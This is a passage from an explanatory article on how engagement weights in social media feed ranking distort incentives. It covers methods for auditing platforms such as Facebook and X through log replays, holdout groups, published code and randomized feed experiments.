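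Correcting one weight can shift this pressure to another action. Narayanan reads the leaked documents as showing that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of a comment high. This would have given posts that provoke comments an advantage over posts that people reshare. He quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said that staff deliberately posted divisive content to get comments. He thinks it quite possible that the fix also backfired, but he has no data from after the change to test this.

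### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone uses it to control something. The version people usually quote came later and is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In a feed, the regularity might be that posts with more comments were more valuable to their readers. Facebook observed such patterns when it ranked the feed in another way. Ranking by comments changes which posts people see and what creators write, so the old pattern may not hold.

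In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law:

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is partly error, so the highest scores tend to include large errors | A video with an accidentally enticing title gets many clicks |
| Extremal | The measure tracks value in the usual range but not at the extremes | BuzzFeed's post with 16,000 comments |
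| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the value that went with it | More comments, but no closer friendships |
| Adversarial | People with goals of their own change what they do in order to score well | Clickbait thumbnails and parties' attack posts |

YouTube's clickbait is mainly adversarial, because creators chose the thumbnails to attract clicks. The parties' negative posts are too, if the parties' own accounts are right. The BuzzFeed post is an extremal failure, because ten comments under a friend's post may well be a conversation, but 16,000 under a publisher's post are more likely to be an argument. The case is also adversarial only if BuzzFeed then gave in to the pressure and made more such posts. Facebook's original plan fits the causal form, because close friends comment on each other's posts, but getting people to comment doesn't make them close friends.

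The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A less noisy measure helps with the regressional form, and a cap on the number of comments that count would help with the extremal one, but neither would stop a party from posting attacks.

### How far to trust the complaints

Peretti had an interest in the outcome because BuzzFeed's business depended on wide distribution on Facebook, and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. The parties had an interest too, since blaming an algorithm for their attack posts would let them avoid responsibility for them.

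Such accounts can be unreliable. Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's talk of a healthier platform was cover for suppressing conservative videos. But by his own account, the videos' performance began to decline in mid-2017, months before Facebook introduced MSI, so something else must have caused at least the start of the decline.

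The other complaints are more credible. Facebook could check Peretti's claim against its own records, and its data scientists took it seriously enough to cite it in a memo about unhealthy side effects. The Polish party admitted to conduct that made it look bad. Parties in several countries also gave Facebook much the same explanation, although they may have picked it up from each other or from the press.

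These accounts are good evidence about incentives, since a party that believes attacks reach more people will change its posts even if it is wrong, but they are poor evidence about the size of the effect. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and Poland had local elections in October 2018 and European elections the following May, when parties might have become more negative anyway. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but the comparison starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which could account for much of the rise. A better test would classify each party's posts before and after MSI launched and compare them with the same party's posts on a platform that hadn't changed its ranking.

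### What ordinary A/B tests miss

A company that tests a new weight wants to know how the platform would change if the weight applied to everyone. An ordinary A/B test can't fully show this, because the weight's effects spread between the test and control groups through friends, training data and creators.

In the simplest case, the new weight leads treated users to comment more, and some of those comments appear under posts by untreated friends, who may reply. If they do, activity rises in both groups, so the difference between the groups understates the weight's effect.

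Shared training data can have the same result. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a test in which a large recommendation system boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Users also consumed more of the new content in control countries where people watched much the same content as users in treated countries. The shared model had probably learned from treated users' reactions which new content was good. The researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

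When two recommendation systems are tested side by side and share data, the worse one can win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a simplified model of recommendation. Suppose one system always shows what has done best so far, and another also tries out unfamiliar posts. On its own, the first can get stuck on mediocre posts. In a joint test, it learns from the second system's discoveries without having to show its own users the unfamiliar posts that turn out badly, so it looks better. If the company then gives it to everyone, the discoveries stop. The paper suggests a warning sign, which is that results across all users get worse as the company expands the test and more of them receive the apparent winner.

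The problem with creators is harder to fix. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feed that starts to show more visual content. Splitting the viewers into two groups can show how viewers respond, but not how the change affects the people who produce that content, because they have viewers in both groups.

Suppose that giving all users a higher reply weight would lead creators to raise the share of quarrelsome posts from 10% to 15%. The company first tests the weight on 1% of users for two weeks. Creators still reach 99% of their audience under the old weight, so they have almost no reason to change. If a few of them do, their new posts are available to users under both weights. The test therefore compares two ways of ranking the same supply of posts and does not measure the change in supply that follows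 the launch.

A holdout group would not reveal how creators respond to new weights, because users who keep the old weights would still choose among posts that creators wrote for the new ones. Facebook's tests of meaningful social interactions (MSI) on some of its users before the launch also could not have shown how publishers and political parties would respond, even if they had run for a year. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

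Researchers have devised tests that measure more of these effects. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes an ordinary A/B test to measure effects on viewers and a separate experiment, which assigns users in clusters, to measure effects on creators. A more thorough method splits creators as well as viewers, so that treated viewers see only treated creators' posts. The new formula then ranks each treated creator's posts for their entire test audience.

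This isolation itself reduces viewing time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. They gave every group the same ranking, so any difference had to come from the experiment's design. Among viewers who could see 10% of creators, viewing time for newly surfaced content was 12.3% lower than among those who could see 70%. In a smaller test with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, it was 29.8% lower. Viewing time across the whole feed fell by about a tenth as much.

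One might expect a very large platform to avoid this loss, since even 10% of its creators produce more than anyone can watch. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare the best matches are. If a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the rest (a heavy-tailed distribution), the proportional loss is roughly

$$
L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}
$$

where *p* is the share of creators that remains and *α* is larger when exceptional matches are less extreme. With *p* at 0.1 and *α* at 10, the loss is 21%. The number of videos on the platform doesn't appear in the formula, so growth doesn't help.

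Even an isolated test has to last long enough for creators to notice the change and adjust. The Polish party's shift became known more than a year after MSI launched, and few companies would run a test for that long.

### When a change does little

When Facebook removed the angry reaction from its ranking formula, users stayed as active as before, probably because the term had already been close to zero for most posts. This is the clearest known case of a weight change with little effect on activity.

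A weight change can also have little effect because few pairs of posts have a flip point between the old weight and the new one. If the posts that attract replies also attract likes, even a large change in the reply weight will move few of them. Where posts rarely spread beyond their first viewers, a loss of visibility doesn't compound, as the first row of the table on spread shows.

Retraining adds little if the model already predicts a user's tastes well. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the share of celebrity videos fell by only 0.05% for the fifth of users who had been getting the most of them, and rose by 1.71% for the middle fifth. Luo and colleagues expected this pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

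Outsiders mostly hear about the changes that caused trouble, since a company has little reason to publicise an experiment in which nothing happened, so the known cases don't show how often a new weight has a large effect. Some behaviour also has causes that ranking doesn't affect. According to internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz saw, no intervention seemed able to stop the decline in original posts on Facebook.

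## Auditing a formula with code or internal data

An A/B test needs live users and takes weeks. An auditor who has a platform's logs can answer some questions sooner by recalculating feeds that users have already seen. The auditor may be an employee, a regulator or an outside researcher to whom the company gives access. Most outsiders have only the published code, so they can run fewer of these checks.

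### Replaying logged feeds

A replay tests different weights on past visits to the feed without changing any user's feed. It requires a record of every candidate post for each visit, the model's predictions for each post, and the weights and multipliers used at the time. The auditor recalculates the scores with the different weights, sorts the posts again, and compares the new order with the old one.

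This invented log has five posts. The original weights are X's from August 2026, which were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and -234 for a report. The auditor wants to know how a reply weight of 2 would have affected the ranking.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Original score | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political insult | 6% | 3% | 0.02% | 0.133 | 0.043 |
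| Parking complaint | 5% | 2% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Joke | 16% | 0.3% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| News report | 8% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.080 | 0.056 |

With the lower weight, the order becomes photo, joke, parking complaint, news report, insult. Five posts form ten pairs, and six of those pairs have changed places. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, turns this count into a number between 1 (the same order) and -1 (the reverse order):

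$$
\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{n(n-1)/2} = 1 - \frac{2 \times 6}{10} = -0.2
$$

Here *D* is the number of reversed pairs and *n* the number of posts. Averaged over a million logged feeds, tau shows how sensitive the ranking is to the reply weight. A swap at the bottom of the feed lowers tau as much as one at the top, so the auditor should also compare the first few places. In this example, both of the top two posts change. The model's predictions add up to 0.11 likes and 0.05 replies for the old pair, and 0.36 likes and 0.005 replies for the new one.

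Those are still predictions. A replay measures only the first effect of a new weight, because the log can't show how the user would have reacted to a feed she never saw, or what would have happened once the model retrained and creators adapted.

Incomplete logs make even that measurement unreliable. An auditor who has only the 35 posts that X shows can reorder them but can't tell whether the new weight would have brought in a post from 200th place. The weights may also differ between users. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), by Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen, examines the code that X published in September 2025. It describes settings that X can change while the system runs and set differently for different experiment groups. The code also has an option, off by default, to vary the weights randomly by user and day.

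Outsiders who lack the platform's predictions can train models to produce their own. Paul Bouchaud did so in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics and Engagement Maximization on Social Media*, combining the models' predictions with the weights that Twitter published in 2023. Across all users, the reconstructed ranking helped members of parliament from mainstream right-wing parties more than those from left-wing ones. For individual users, it tended to amplify politicians they already agreed with. Errors in Bouchaud's models could have moved posts that Twitter's own model would have left in place.

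### Removing one term at a time

The same log can show how much each action contributes to the order. The auditor sets one weight to zero, leaves the others alone, and counts the pairs that change places. With the original weights, the five posts give these results:

| Term removed | New order | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Photo, joke, news, complaint, insult | 7 |
| Likes | Insult, complaint, news, joke, photo | 3 |
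| Reports | Insult, complaint, photo, joke, news | 0 |

Removing the report term has no visible effect at the current weights, because the insult's lead from replies exceeds the penalty. If the reply weight were 2, removing the report term would lift the insult from last place to second and reverse three pairs. Removing terms one at a time can therefore miss a safeguard that matters only at other settings. To catch such cases, the auditor has to change two or more weights together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

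This method also fails when a company moves a preference from the formula into the prediction model. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers, and an auditor could have set that multiplier to 1. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 the explicit boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. The post author's verified status had become an input to the prediction model, which might use it to raise or lower a prediction.

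To measure the effect of verified status, an auditor would have to run the model twice on the same post, once with the author marked as verified and once without. Bekavac and Mayer list this comparison among the things researchers should request from X. The comparison could still understate the advantage. If subscribers write longer posts, for example, length may act as a partial proxy for their status even when the auditor hides it.

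### Testing for a jump at a cutoff

A cutoff gives the auditor a natural comparison, since posts just below it and just above it should otherwise be much alike. For the spam rule described earlier, which demotes posts that a classifier rates at 80% or more, the auditor needs the classifier's estimates and the number of people each post reached. The jump at the cutoff is

$$
J = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x]
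$$

where *x* is the estimate, *c* is the cutoff and *Y* is the number of viewers. The first term is the average reach just above the cutoff and the second is the average just below it. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose posts that the classifier rates just under 80% reach 1,000 people on average and those it rates just over 80% reach 150. Crossing the cutoff then reduces a post's reach by about 850 people. The auditor can also have people read 200 posts from just above the cutoff. If 70 turn out to be harmless, 35% of the borderline demotions are mistakes, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable. The result doesn't apply to posts rated at 95%, where the error rate may be much lower.

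Comparing posts just above and just below a cutoff is unreliable if creators can choose which side their posts fall on. At X's ten-second minimum for video views, the clips just over ten seconds may come from professionals who padded them, and those clips might do better regardless of the cutoff. An unusually large number of clips just above the cutoff would be a warning sign of this.

Facebook's staff looked into such errors. Gizmodo (2022) published a batch of the documents that Haugen leaked. It lists a 2021 warning that certain demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses, and another document on how to measure the "collateral damage" that demotions can do to people's feeds.

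### Keeping some users on another feed

An auditor needs a holdout group to see how people's behaviour changes over months, because logs can't show this. The company keeps the group on an older or simpler feed, and the auditor can compare it with everyone else on any outcome the company records.

Twitter created such a group when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, keeping a random 1% of users on a chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used it in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) to compare the reach of tweets by elected politicians in seven countries. In simplified form, their measure was

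$$
a = \frac{\text{share of the ranked group reached}}{\text{share of the chronological group reached}} - 1
$$

so a value of 100% means that ranking doubled a party's reach. In Canada, the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that Twitter's ranked timeline favoured those parties in 2020, when the researchers collected the data. It doesn't show why, because the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one in its sources of posts, predictions, weights and filters, and the holdout measured their combined effect. Bekavac and Mayer suggest pairing such results with code, which could help trace a skew to one of these parts. Users in the chronological group also saw retweets by people whose own timelines were ranked,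 so the comparison probably doesn't capture the full effect of ranking.

Facebook tried a more drastic comparison in February 2018, when a researcher switched off most of the News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. Alex Kantrowitz, who reported the leaked results in his newsletter Big Technology in 2021, wrote that engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and content from Facebook groups rose to the top. Facebook still made more money from these users, who scrolled further and saw more ads. Short-term advertising revenue alone therefore can't explain the company's choice to keep ranking.

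The presentation "Is Ranking Good?", written three months later, described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal", according to Gizmodo. But if its author was right that ranking encourages people to befriend those they don't care about, the 2018 experiment exaggerated the benefit of ranking, because it gave people an unranked feed from networks they had built while their feeds were ranked. If Facebook had never ranked posts, they might have chosen fewer friends and joined fewer groups.

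To keep a holdout, the company also has to maintain the old system, and the people in the group miss every improvement. As the ordinary feed changes, the comparison covers more differences at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Checking outcomes that the formula leaves out

Twitter's formula had no term for political parties, so neither a replay nor removing a term would have revealed the skew that Huszár and colleagues found. Someone had to decide that political reach mattered and label the politicians' tweets. An audit can find a side effect only if someone has thought to label the data for it, whether by politics, language, accuracy or the viewer's age.

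Labels used for auditing can draw objections. Twitter's 2023 code marked authors as Democrats or Republicans. According to comments in the code, Twitter used the labels only for metrics, to make sure that changes didn't harm "one group over others". Kylie Robison reported in Fortune that Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that the system shouldn't divide people in this way. Without the labels, though, staff would have had no direct way to tell whether a new weight helped one party.

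Bekavac and Mayer found a successor in the 2025 code. X's Grok model can label a post as left, right or neutral, and the system can log how many posts of each kind a viewer received. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. The logging is off by default, but if X turned it on, an auditor could compare these counts before and after a change of weights. X could also use these records to infer a viewer's political interests, and Bekavac and Mayer warn that labelling identifiable users' posts comes close to processing data that European privacy law specially protects.

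The counts would also include Grok's errors in labeling posts as left or right, since the release doesn't define either label. An auditor would have to check a sample by hand before trusting the counts.

### What published code can and cannot replace

When Twitter released its code in March 2023, Musk promised that outsiders could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show to users. Narayanan disagreed in his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that feeds that rank by engagement follow a well-known template, so the code reveals little about their effects. The configuration, including which signals the feed uses and how it defines engagement, matters more, and a company can publish it without the code.

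The data matters more than the algorithm, since two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. But Narayanan thought Twitter could not release its data or trained models without violating users' privacy. Twitter suggested training on simulated data instead. Engineers can learn from this how to build such a system, but not what Twitter's own system promotes.

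The work of Bekavac and Mayer shows how far a careful reader can get with code alone. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code until they reached its source or something missing from the release. They sorted each component by how much of it an outsider could inspect:

| What an outsider can see | Example from X's 2025 code |
|---|---|
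| The rule and its numbers | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible |
| The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 |
| A request to a hidden system, and its answer | Grok's judgement that a post is spam |
| A name only | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to enter the feed |

An audit of X's feed code found 13 missing items that the running system depends on, including the ranking models and the actual weights. It also found 36 settings that looked missing but belonged to old code that no current part of the feed uses, including 17 weights from the 2023 ranker. An auditor who didn't check which code runs could have reported on a ranking system that X had already abandoned.

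X published a rewritten version of its algorithm in January 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted" and said it made real auditing impossible. X had withheld the weights, citing security. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else X changes. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

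Lazzaroni also said, incorrectly, that the 2023 version ranked posts by their actual likes and shares. Twitter's formula already used predicted actions. His objection about the missing model applied to both releases.

The release of August 2026 dealt with several of these complaints:

| Objection | Position since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No weights | X publishes them |
| No filters | X publishes many, but withholds some cutoffs, its Grok systems for predicting rule violations, and the instructions for its reply-spam classifier |
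| No model to run | X supplies a small one |
| No training data | Not among the additions that X announced |
| Code soon out of date | X has published several changes to the weights since |
| No proof that this code runs the feed | Still true |

Publishing the weights was the largest improvement because it lets outsiders work out exchange rates between actions, as earlier sections did, but it doesn't give them the predictions for real posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, pointed out in an interview relayed by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people can run the ranker outside the company. However, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code, describes the supplied model as a small demonstration version of about three gigabytes. X's documentation states that the live feed uses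 a larger model but doesn't give its size.

Suppose that, among the five invented posts, the live model gives the insult a 3% chance of a reply and the small model gives it 2%. With identical weights, the insult's score falls from 0.133 to 0.083 and its rank from first to fourth. An outsider running the small model would wrongly conclude that X had ranked the insult low.

X's code shows what happens to a reply after a language model flags it as coordinated spam, but X left out the model's instructions for identifying such spam, which also limits the audit of demotions. According to a comment in the code, the omission is meant to reduce "gameability". Narayanan had answered this argument in 2023, noting that companies can detect gaming and make ranking harder to exploit. His answer is stronger for weights than for spam instructions, since a spammer with the exact wording could test messages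 against it until one got through. X could show the instructions to a few auditors without publishing them.

Even with complete instructions, an auditor would also need Grok's stored labels to reproduce every decision. Bekavac and Mayer note that X stores Grok's label for each post, and that running the model again on the same post may give a different one.

### "Under the Hood"

Alongside the August code, X began testing an account report named "Under the Hood". It lets users download a file of the labels X has put on their account or posts over the past month. According to Business Standard, the account must be at least a year old, have posted at least ten times in the previous month, and belong to a randomly chosen pilot group.

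The file shows whether a rule applied to a particular person, which the code can't show. A user who finds a spam label in her file can look up its effect in the code and learn, for example, that it hides her posts from people who don't follow her. X wants people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", according to the announcement quoted in Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). One user's file is not enough to judge that, because she would also have to know how often X labels similar accounts and whether her label was correct.

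The labels also can't explain most low reach. A post with no label may have had low predictions, and neither the coverage nor X's description mentions predictions or scores in the file. Coleman suggested that users give their account data and the source code to a chatbot to find out what affects their posts. A chatbot could explain the labels, but it would have to guess at the predictions. Bekavac and Mayer also used a language model to trace connections in X's code and then checked every claim against the code themselves.

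Researchers could collect files from many users and test whether labels are more common for one language or political group. People who suspect that X has restricted them would be most likely to send in their files, so the sample would probably overstate how common labels are. X could avoid this bias by giving researchers anonymous totals for the whole pilot group.

### Whether the published code is what runs

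All of these readings assume that the public code matches the live system. Onyx Digital Intelligence could not verify this for the August release and argues that nobody outside X can without the production model. Readers on Slashdot raised the same doubt, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not the settings that staff can adjust while it runs. It is sensible to suspect the settings, because faking hundreds of thousands of lines would take a lot of work, while using a different value for one weight would leave no trace in the public code.

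X's record gives some reason to doubt that its published code matches the code it runs. In March 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. Social Media Today writes that X never updated that code, but Bekavac and Mayer found two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, more than two years apart. X has updated its new code much more often since August 2026. Frequent updates make an unintentional mismatch less likely, but they don't prove that X uses the published values.

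X allowed outside specialists in recommendation systems to review the code before the August release. Business Standard doesn't name them or report what they found. If they saw only the files that X was about to publish, they could judge whether the code was coherent and complete, but not whether X was running it.

An auditor inside X, or a regulator with the power to demand records, could replay past rankings to determine whether X uses its published formula. The auditor would take a random sample of feeds that users had received, along with the logged predictions, and recalculate the rankings using the published weights, filters and multipliers. If X uses the published formula, tau should be 1 for nearly every feed, except those served to users in experiments or during an update. If X secretly boosted an account, that account's posts would repeatedly rank higher than their recalculated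 scores would place them. The auditor would have to draw the sample directly from the live system, because a company that wanted to hide a boost could also falsify the logs.

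## Auditing from outside by comparing feeds

Researchers who can't see a platform's logs can still compare the feeds it delivers. They can set up their own accounts, record what real users see, look for sudden changes in public view counts, or randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them later. Companies rarely cooperate with experiments on their platforms, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), so several of these methods run in the user's browser and don't need the company's permission.

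### Test accounts

A test account is one that a researcher creates and operates, usually with a script. The researcher decides whom it follows and what it likes, so two accounts can differ in a single habit. Suppose twenty new accounts follow the same 100 people. Ten reply to political posts, and the other ten only like them. After a week, hostile posts make up 18% of the feeds in the first group and 12% in the second. If that difference is much larger than the differences among accounts that behaved identically, replying probably caused it.

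Test accounts show how a feed responds to certain actions, but not whether people typically act that way. Studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Many researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led users to more and more extreme videos. A test account that clicks on every recommendation could find a path to such videos that hardly anyone takes.

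A test account also has only a few days of history, whereas a regular user may have years. The platform's predictions for the two could differ a great deal even if it applies the same weights to both.

### Sudden breaks in view counts

X displays a view count on each post, so anyone can check whether an account's reach changed abruptly. The researcher collects several months of counts and fits a trend with a step in it:

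$$
\log V_t = a + bt + c\,D_t + e_t
$$

*Vₜ* is the number of views of a post published on day *t*, *a* and *b* describe the ordinary trend, and *eₜ* is the remaining variation. *Dₜ* is 0 before the suspected change and 1 afterwards. With natural logarithms, a *c* of 0.69 means the account's views doubled at that date.

The step could have an innocent cause, such as news coverage of the account or a change in how the platform counts views. If similar accounts rose at the same time, the cause was probably not specific to one of them. Researchers who search many dates for a break, instead of testing one they already suspect, need a stricter standard of proof. At the usual 5% level, tests of 200 dates would produce about ten apparent breaks even if nothing had changed.

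This method could detect a change like the thousandfold boost that Platformer reported for Elon Musk's posts in February 2023, because the boost applied to one account from a known date. Auditors could not infer the multiplier from the size of the jump in reach, though, because reach doesn't rise in proportion to score.

### Recording real feeds

Users can donate data by giving researchers a file of their activity or by installing a browser extension that records their feed. Donated feeds reflect years of real behaviour, but they come from volunteers and contain only the posts the platform showed them. To measure the ranking's effect, researchers also need a feed without it for comparison. On X, they can use the chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows.

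Paul Bouchaud and two co-authors made this comparison on Twitter and found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues thought users might have wanted the more emotional tweets from the people they follow, so they asked users about each tweet.

In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. An extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked timeline and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

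| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | -0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | -0.18 |

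Users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, but on politics, where the ranking added the most anger, they preferred the latest tweets from the accounts they followed.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. Ranking had also already influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline. Users had followed some accounts because the ranked feed showed them, and the people posting may have learned to write what the ranking promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison probably understates the long-term effect of ranking.

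Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users ranked their personal values on a standard scale of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension recorded their "For You" and chronological feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

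They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. Suppose a user ranks five values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, achievement, while the feed favours them in the order security, tradition, achievement, caring, nature. The ranks differ by 3, 3, 1, 3 and 2, so

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{5 \times 24} = -0.6
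$$

where *d* is the difference in rank for each value and *n* is the number of values.

The values expressed in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with users' own values, at 0.30 on average. The values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at -0.15 overall, -0.23 for Democrats and -0.04 for Republicans. The ranking favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and respect for rules, and demoted posts about caring for others. In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive, so the gap between the parties is better established than any misalignment for Republicans.

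Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared every user with one set of amplification estimates for the whole sample. If so, the negative correlation reflects a general tilt in X's ranking and doesn't show that X steered users towards posts they would individually reject.

### Switching feeds at random

Recordings show what a feed contains. To learn what it does to people, researchers have to decide at random who gets which feed.

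In the best-known experiment of this kind, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They reported in 2023 that the political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but that they had detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes up to three months later. Many readers took this as evidence that feed ranking has little political influence.

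Later researchers have questioned that conclusion. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people post. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) add that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. If a company tightened its moderation for an election, for example, the ranked feed would be milder than usual and the comparison would understate the ranking's normal effect.

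The researchers' main objection is that switching off a ranked feed may not undo its earlier effects. They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment switched ranking on for some people and off for others.

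| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching ranking on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected polarisation or party loyalty. According to a University of St.Gallen summary, political identity may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

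The asymmetry looks real. If switching off had fully reversed the effect, the index would have moved by -0.12. The reported p-value for switching off implies a range of about -0.03 to 0.06, which excludes that value.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute it to changes in whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservative activists, and some users who saw them began following those activists. Users still follow these accounts after ranking is turned off. As evidence, the researchers found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

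This would also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, but the researchers didn't test it there. They also couldn't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to ranking. Only about 1,200 participants started with that feed. The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to settle this. The evidence on feed content is even weaker, because only 599 participants ran the recording extension at the end.

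### Moving posts within a feed

An extension can also change a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study of 1,256 participants on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The study later appeared in *Science*.

When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The server then returned the posts in a new order, which added about three seconds to the feed's first load.

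After three days with unchanged feeds, the participants entered a week of treatment. In one experiment the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In a parallel experiment it inserted extra ones, taken from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged order. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100:

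| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | -91% | +23% |
| Warmth after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | -2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | -4.8 to -0.2 |
| Anger reported in the feed, from 0 to 100 | -5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate a two-degree change with about three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties. But the confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The effect on anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

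The two treatments also changed warmth by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with their different sizes. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed, so the extension removed almost 10% of the feed in one experiment, but it added little more than 2% in the other. The added posts may have been more provocative than the ones participants would normally see, or chance may have enlarged their effect.

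The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. This is encouraging for a platform that wants to reduce hostility, but the study was too small to rule out a commercially important loss. In the experiment that added posts, for example, the repost rate was 1.07% in the treated group and 0.52% in the control group, and even this roughly twofold difference was not statistically significant.

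### Why the results differ

The four studies that looked for political effects on users measured different things after different lengths of time:

| Study | Platform and year | What changed | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off for up to three months | No detectable effect on attitudes or polarisation |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Source of the tweets that users judged | Worse view of opponents right after reading |
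| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off for seven weeks | More conservative attitudes when switched on, no effect on polarisation |
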